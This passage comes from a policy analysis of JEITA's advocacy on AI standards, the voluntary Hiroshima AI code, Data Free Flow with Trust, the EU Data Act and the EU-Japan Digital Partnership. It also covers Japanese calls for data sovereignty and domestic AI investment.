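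Standards are also the most direct way for JEITA and its members to influence foreign rules. JEITA takes part in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and Hitachi has appointed three experts to it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, covers functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and Hitachi says it helped shape the report's core concept for these functions. The concept resembles JEITA's 2020 argument about fail-safes.

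Engineers can measure whether a safeguard works, but deciding how much bias is acceptable in hiring or lending is a political choice. Companies can usually afford to send more experts to standards meetings than civil-society groups can.

A more basic objection is that the code is voluntary. A company can ignore it or report only what makes it look good, and a company that follows it closely must still comply with the AI Act. The OECD warns that reporting "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", and that recognition under the process does not certify compliance even with the Hiroshima code.

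The associations argue that voluntary guidelines can adapt as technology changes, and that governments can use the code as a common starting point for their own rules. They do not claim that the code replaces the law. Japan has incorporated the Hiroshima principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, but those guidelines are also voluntary, so they are a weak test of that argument. The EU had largely settled its high-risk requirements before the G7 finished the code, and none of the main changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI brought the Act closer to the code.

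A better argument for the code is that customers can enforce it without any new law. A large buyer, for example, could make a good report a condition of its contracts. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, including NEC and Fujitsu. Some wrote their reports for business customers, who could use them to choose suppliers. Others hoped that links between the framework and national laws would save them from reporting the same things twice.

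That works only if customers can compare the reports, which was hard in the first round. Ema and colleagues found that one company had filed about 10 pages and another about 60, and that companies used words such as "safety" and "transparency" in different senses. Many interviewees were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. The second version's simpler structure and separate roles may fix part of this. When the researchers showed a sample ranking at a meeting in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. Their objection was reasonable, because under a crude ranking a company could get a worse score for being candid. But companies gain little from writing a thorough report if customers cannot tell it from a thin one.

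Certification, which Tech7 proposed in 2025, would address this more directly because an outside body would check what companies wrote. Even then, a Japanese exporter would avoid a second assessment only if the EU agreed to recognise the first. The closest proposal to this recognition in the 2026 declaration is a "G7 Digital Business Passport", under which G7 countries would recognise compliance with each other's rules. Tech7 proposed it to help small digital businesses operate across borders, and did not extend it to high-risk AI systems.

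## Data Free Flow with Trust and cooperation between Japan and the EU

Companies that train or run AI in several countries have to move data between them, so JEITA also argues for compatible rules on data. Its argument builds on Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), Japan's proposal that data should cross borders freely where countries protect privacy, security and intellectual property. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced DFFT in Davos on 23 January 2019, in a speech published as the Government of Japan's *Toward a New Era of "Hope-Driven Economy"* (2019). He wanted that year's G20 summit in Osaka to start talks on data governance under the WTO.

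### What "trust" covers and who works on it

Countries disagree about how much of each protection is enough. JEITA acknowledged this in a February 2022 joint paper with DIGITALEUROPE and JBCE, *Industry Recommendations for further EU-Japan Digital Cooperation toward the forthcoming EU-Japan Summit*, which stated that there was "no common understanding of what trust means in DFFT".

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders endorsed the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, a new body to work on such problems. Taro Kono, a former Japanese digital minister, explains in the McCain Institute's *Data Free Flow with Trust* that the arrangement combines an OECD committee with working groups of officials and outside experts because most of the technical expertise lies in companies and universities. The OECD set up its DFFT Expert Community in December 2023.

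The G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* (2023) suggested four first projects:

- making national rules on data transfers easier to find, possibly through an international repository
- finding common ways to comply with those rules in particular sectors, such as cross-border payments
- documenting uses of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without fully revealing it
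- winning more support for OECD principles on government access to personal data held by companies

These projects could make existing laws easier to follow, but they would not change what the laws require.

The CT scanner company described earlier could use scans from its German hospital customer to retrain its lung-nodule software for European patients. If the software ran on servers in Japan, every new scan would also have to be sent there. Scans are personal health data, and the GDPR restricts their export. But since January 2019 the EU and Japan have recognised each other's data protection laws as adequate, so the hospital can send scans to the company without the special contracts that transfers to many other countries need. The hospital still needs a legal ground for letting the company train on them. Without the mutual recognition, the company might have to keep separate servers and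 engineers in Europe.

### What Tech7 asked for and what governments delivered

In April 2023, four years after Abe's speech, Tech7 wrote that DFFT was widely understood but had produced "few concrete results". The associations wanted the G7 to put provisions on data flows into every trade agreement under negotiation and to advance the WTO talks on electronic commerce. They asked governments not to impose "unjustified localization measures", meaning requirements to store or process data locally or to use local data centres. They also objected to forced access to source code, algorithms and cryptographic information.

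The hardest question is what counts as "unjustified". A government that keeps health records or defence data within its borders will usually think it has a good reason, and Tech7 offered no test for telling a good reason from a pretext.

The agreement that WTO negotiators published in July 2024 omits the rules Tech7 wanted most, which covered data flows, localisation and source code. The United States had withdrawn its support for these provisions in October 2023. The agreement does ban customs duties on electronic transmissions between its members, as Tech7 had also requested. In May 2026 Tech7 was still asking governments to bring the agreement into force and to join the interim arrangements for applying it.

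Japan and the EU went further on their own by adding a protocol on data flows to their trade agreement. The protocol, in force since 1 July 2024, bars each side from requiring companies to store or process data on its territory, with exceptions for legitimate public policy aims and the protection of personal data. This is the clearest result so far on JEITA's request on data localisation, but it binds only two of the G7 partners, and each can still invoke the exceptions.

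By 2026, Tech7 was emphasizing technical solutions more. It asked for interoperable standards, shared frameworks for cross-border data access, and privacy-enhancing technologies. It also wanted banks, technology firms and telecoms companies to exchange information on fraud in real time.

Federated learning is one such technology. The scanner company would send its model to the hospital, which would train it on its own scans and return only the changed parameters, so the scans would never leave Germany. The company could then combine these parameters with those from other hospitals. But parameters can reveal something about the data behind them, and protecting against this, for example by adding random noise, can make the model less accurate. Regulators also still have to decide when parameters count as personal data, so the technology reduces the need for legal agreement but does not remove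 it.

The OECD's *Data free flow with trust* describes the Expert Community as helping to turn the concept into practical policy solutions. The Global Solutions Initiative (2026) is less optimistic and finds that trust remains difficult to put into practice even with the Expert Community in place. The bilateral results support that view. Data now moves more easily in some cases, mostly because two governments negotiated over specific laws.

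### JEITA's objections to the EU Data Act

JEITA supports free data flows but objects to compulsory sharing. It set out its objections on 10 May 2022 in comments on the Commission's proposal for a Data Act (JEITA, 2022). The proposal gave users of connected products, such as cars and factory machines, the right to obtain the data those products generate and to have it sent to another company. This matters for AI because machine makers often hold the operating data that a rival would need to train AI tools, such as one that predicts breakdowns.

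JEITA wanted companies to share data through voluntary contracts, encouraged by incentives and model terms. It argued that compulsory sharing would discourage investment in data businesses. It said that company secrets include even which data a device uses and how and when it collects them, and that forcing all companies to disclose this information was "simply out of the question". It wanted any compulsory access to cover only data that the user had intentionally recorded.

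Voluntary contracts work well when both sides can bargain. A small factory that has already bought a machine has little power to reject the maker's terms, and an independent repair firm has even less. JEITA raised a similar imbalance in 2021, when it worried about subcontracted AI developers with powerful customers, but in this case many of its own members would be the stronger party.

The EU adopted the Data Act as Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, and most of it has applied since 12 September 2025. It kept compulsory access, free of charge to the user, though a company can charge a business that receives the data at the user's request. But it gives trade secrets more protection than the proposal did, in three steps:

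1. The company identifies the secrets and agrees confidentiality measures with the user before disclosing them.
2. If they can't agree, or the user breaks the agreement, the company can withhold the data or stop sharing them.
3. In exceptional cases, it can refuse access to specific data if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards.

The company must justify a refusal in writing and notify the authorities, and the user can challenge the refusal. This is a reasonable compromise because it protects real secrets without letting the company treat all the data its machine records as secret.

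The final law addressed some of JEITA's practical concerns. JEITA had warned that continuous, real-time data sharing might be impossible, and the law requires it only where technically feasible. JEITA had also asked for security to be a condition of access, and the law lets companies and users agree to restrict access that would undermine a product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people.

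The outcome on consumer electronics was less favourable. The draft listed excluded devices, such as smartphones and cameras, and JEITA wanted to add televisions, projectors, printers and copiers. Legislators dropped the list and instead excluded the content that people record or play, and the data generated when they do so. A smart television's other data can still fall under the Act.

JEITA also opposed giving public bodies compulsory access to companies' data, and wanted them to pay market prices. The law kept this power for cases of "exceptional need". Outside emergencies, a public body can demand only non-personal data, for a specific task set by law, and only after trying other routes, including buying the data at market rates. The public body must then pay the company's costs and a reasonable margin. In emergencies, larger companies must provide the data free. The Commission proposed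 in November 2025 to limit the power to public emergencies, which would bring the law closer to JEITA's position.

The request most relevant to DFFT concerned Article 27 of the draft. JEITA feared that the article's duties on cloud providers could restrict ordinary transfers of non-personal data abroad. It asked the EU to clarify that the article targeted demands from foreign governments, and to deal with such demands through the OECD rather than by imposing duties on providers. The final article, now Article 32, refers to "governmental access and transfer", which largely settles the first point, but it keeps the duties on providers.

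Large European companies, including Siemens and SAP, also pressed for stronger trade-secret protection during negotiations on the law, so JEITA cannot take sole credit for these changes.

### From the 2022 recommendations to the Digital Partnership

Two days after JEITA sent its Data Act comments, Japan and the EU launched their Digital Partnership at a summit in Tokyo. JEITA, DIGITALEUROPE and JBCE had prepared joint recommendations for that summit in February 2022. The recommendations had 12 points, on topics from semiconductors to blockchain. The associations wanted Japan and the EU to lead international talks on the requirements for trust in data flows, and to ensure that governments do not force companies to hand over data.

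The associations asked for closely aligned requirements for both high-risk and other AI systems, "regardless of their soft-law or hard-law approaches". This was ambitious, since the EU was preparing binding duties and Japan relied on guidance. The associations saw international standards as a way to connect the two approaches. European and Japanese standards bodies were planning a joint working group on AI, and the associations expected its work to support both the AI Act and Japan's guidelines.

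An official from Japan's Digital Agency later called the recommendations a catalyst for the Partnership, according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *Towards a New Dimension of EU-Japan Digital Partnership* (2025). This is weak evidence of influence, because he was speaking at a seminar that JEITA co-hosted and the governments already had the idea. DIGITALEUROPE's page on the recommendations (2022) dates the proposal for a partnership to the May 2021 summit, nine months before the associations wrote them. The associations probably did help to shape the agenda.

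JEITA has since used the Partnership mainly to bring officials and companies together. In March 2025 it organised an online seminar on the AI Act with the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation, which the EU and METI fund. According to the Centre's summary, *EU-Japan Digital Partnership Webinar*, a Commission adviser defended the Act as intervening "only where necessary". A Japanese Cabinet Office official presented the bill that became Japan's AI law.

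The most concrete proposal came from Marco Canton, a Fujitsu executive who chairs JBCE's Digital Innovation Committee. He suggested a joint AI sandbox where companies would test systems from a different sector each year, with industry helping to choose the sector. JEITA did not make this proposal, but it resembles the cross-border sandboxes that Tech7 supported in 2023. The sandbox could show companies where Japanese and EU requirements differ in practice. But a test in Japan would save an exporter little work unless European authorities accepted the results, which the summary of Canton's talk does not address. Neither of the next two ministerial meetings announced such a sandbox.

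### The 2025 and 2026 Partnership Councils

Ministers and the Commission review the Partnership about once a year. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the third meeting* (2025), issued in Tokyo in May, mostly promised further work. The two sides were preparing an arrangement on AI cooperation and discussing a possible working group on data.

Japan and the EU had made more progress by the time they met in Brussels a year later, according to the Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026). They decided to launch the data working group, which will try to make their data policies and technical systems work together. They had also concluded talks on extending the EU's 2019 adequacy decision to academia and research, which it did not originally cover. The extension would help the scanner company if it developed its software with a Japanese university. Talks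 on the public sector continue.

Batteries are the best working example of DFFT. European carmakers need carbon-footprint data from their battery suppliers, some of them Japanese, to meet EU rules. Japan's Ouranos Ecosystem has a platform for tracing batteries, while the European car industry has its own data network, Catena-X. The two sides are connecting these systems so that a supplier can report once, through the one it already uses. JEITA is pursuing something similar for electronics. It plans to test the exchange of carbon data along supply chains between Taiwan and Japan, and its new study group on industrial data aims to connect Japanese data networks with those abroad.

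Progress on AI rules was slower. The 2026 statement refers to an AI cooperation arrangement covering research, innovation and safety, but does not make clear whether the two sides had signed it or only restated their intention to. On regulation, they acknowledged the importance of closer cooperation "to enhance mutual understanding of governance frameworks", which falls well short of the aligned requirements the associations sought in 2022. There was more progress on the associations' requests on research and standards. The EU and Japan agreed in principle on Japan's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and welcomed closer ties between Japan's standards committee and CENELEC, the European electrical standards body.

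### Domestic AI and data sovereignty

JEITA asks for open markets abroad, but it also wants Japan to depend less on foreign technology. On 31 March 2026, its Technology Strategy Board published *IT/エレクトロニクス産業の競争力強化と日本の勝ち筋*, which recommends how the Japanese government should carry out its new science and technology plan. The board wants the government to lead investment in domestic computing capacity, AI models and chips to avoid relying too heavily on foreign tools. It also wants a distributed cloud, run by several Japanese vendors, that could withstand geopolitical shocks and service shutdowns.

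The board's call for "data sovereignty" seems compatible with Tech7's opposition to data localisation. JEITA does not define the term, but uses it alongside plans for sharing data, and does not ask the government in these passages to keep data in Japan. It cites European data spaces, where companies exchange data while keeping control over their use. One proposal is a "JAPAN AI Space" that would link companies' AI systems through federated learning and similar methods. The board also asks for guidelines on DFFT and for continued work on the Hiroshima AI Process. It wants Japanese AI models to reflect Japanese values without building those values in permanently, so that developers can adapt the models to other countries' rules.

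Data sovereignty in this sense is compatible with open data flows and may even help them, since companies share data more readily when they keep control of it. Public investment in domestic AI doesn't block data flows either, because it gives Japanese buyers another option and they can still choose a foreign one.

JEITA's Technology Strategy Board asks for industrial policy and subsidies on grounds of economic security, which conflicts with JEITA's position on trade. JEITA's activity plan for 2026 criticises protectionist rules that countries justify by economic security, and gives industrial policy and subsidies as examples. The two positions come from different parts of JEITA, a technology board headed by Toshiba and a trade committee chaired by Fujitsu. JEITA could say that it objects only to support that shuts out foreign competitors, but neither document makes that distinction.

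Cloud procurement would test this. Japan could pay for a domestic cloud and still let foreign providers compete, as long as public bodies can choose freely. Requiring public bodies to use Japanese vendors would discriminate by nationality, whereas Tech7 asked G7 governments in 2023 to give service providers non-discriminatory or reciprocal treatment wherever they are headquartered. European governments could then cite Japan's example when they favour their own suppliers over Fujitsu or NEC. Some European firms already want more technological independence. At the seminar JEITA co-hosted in October 2025, Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance called for "technological sovereignty" to reduce dependence on foreign, mainly American, providers.

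Tech7's 2026 declaration offers a way to reconcile the two aims. Tech7 accepts that governments may support strategic sectors, but wants them to judge technology providers by "clear, objective and risk-based criteria". For instance, Japan could require any cloud provider to keep operating through a foreign shutdown, and let foreign companies compete if they can prove they would. JEITA's recommendations, by contrast, specify that resilience should come from Japanese vendors.
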